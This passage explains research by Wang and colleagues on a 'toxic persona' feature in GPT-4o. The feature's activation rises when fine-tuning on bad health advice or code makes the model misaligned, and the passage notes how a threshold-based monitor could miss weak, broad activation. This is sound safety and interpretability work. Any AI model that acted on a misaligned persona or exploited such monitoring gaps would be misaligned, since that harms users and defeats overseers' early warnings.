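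They compared the average activations of 2.1 million features before and after such training, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehavior. One feature, which they labeled "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model, and the size of the increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they tested. Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. These results support the label better than top-activating examples alone would.

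The feature's average activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the test for misaligned behavior. The models misbehaved on that test only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

A feature's average activation can reveal a change that no single activation would. But the average rises by 0.1 whether the feature's activation rises by 10 on 1% of tokens or by 0.1 on every token. A monitor that flags high values would detect the first change and probably miss the second. The published averages are consistent with either, so we can't tell from them whether the early warning came from weak activations.

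Wang and colleagues didn't propose a fixed threshold for this warning, and they point out that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the training examples, without those prompts, the toxic persona feature still came 58th. Someone looking for an unknown problem could have found the feature by reading the labels near the top of the list, but would have needed further experiments to learn that it was the one to watch.
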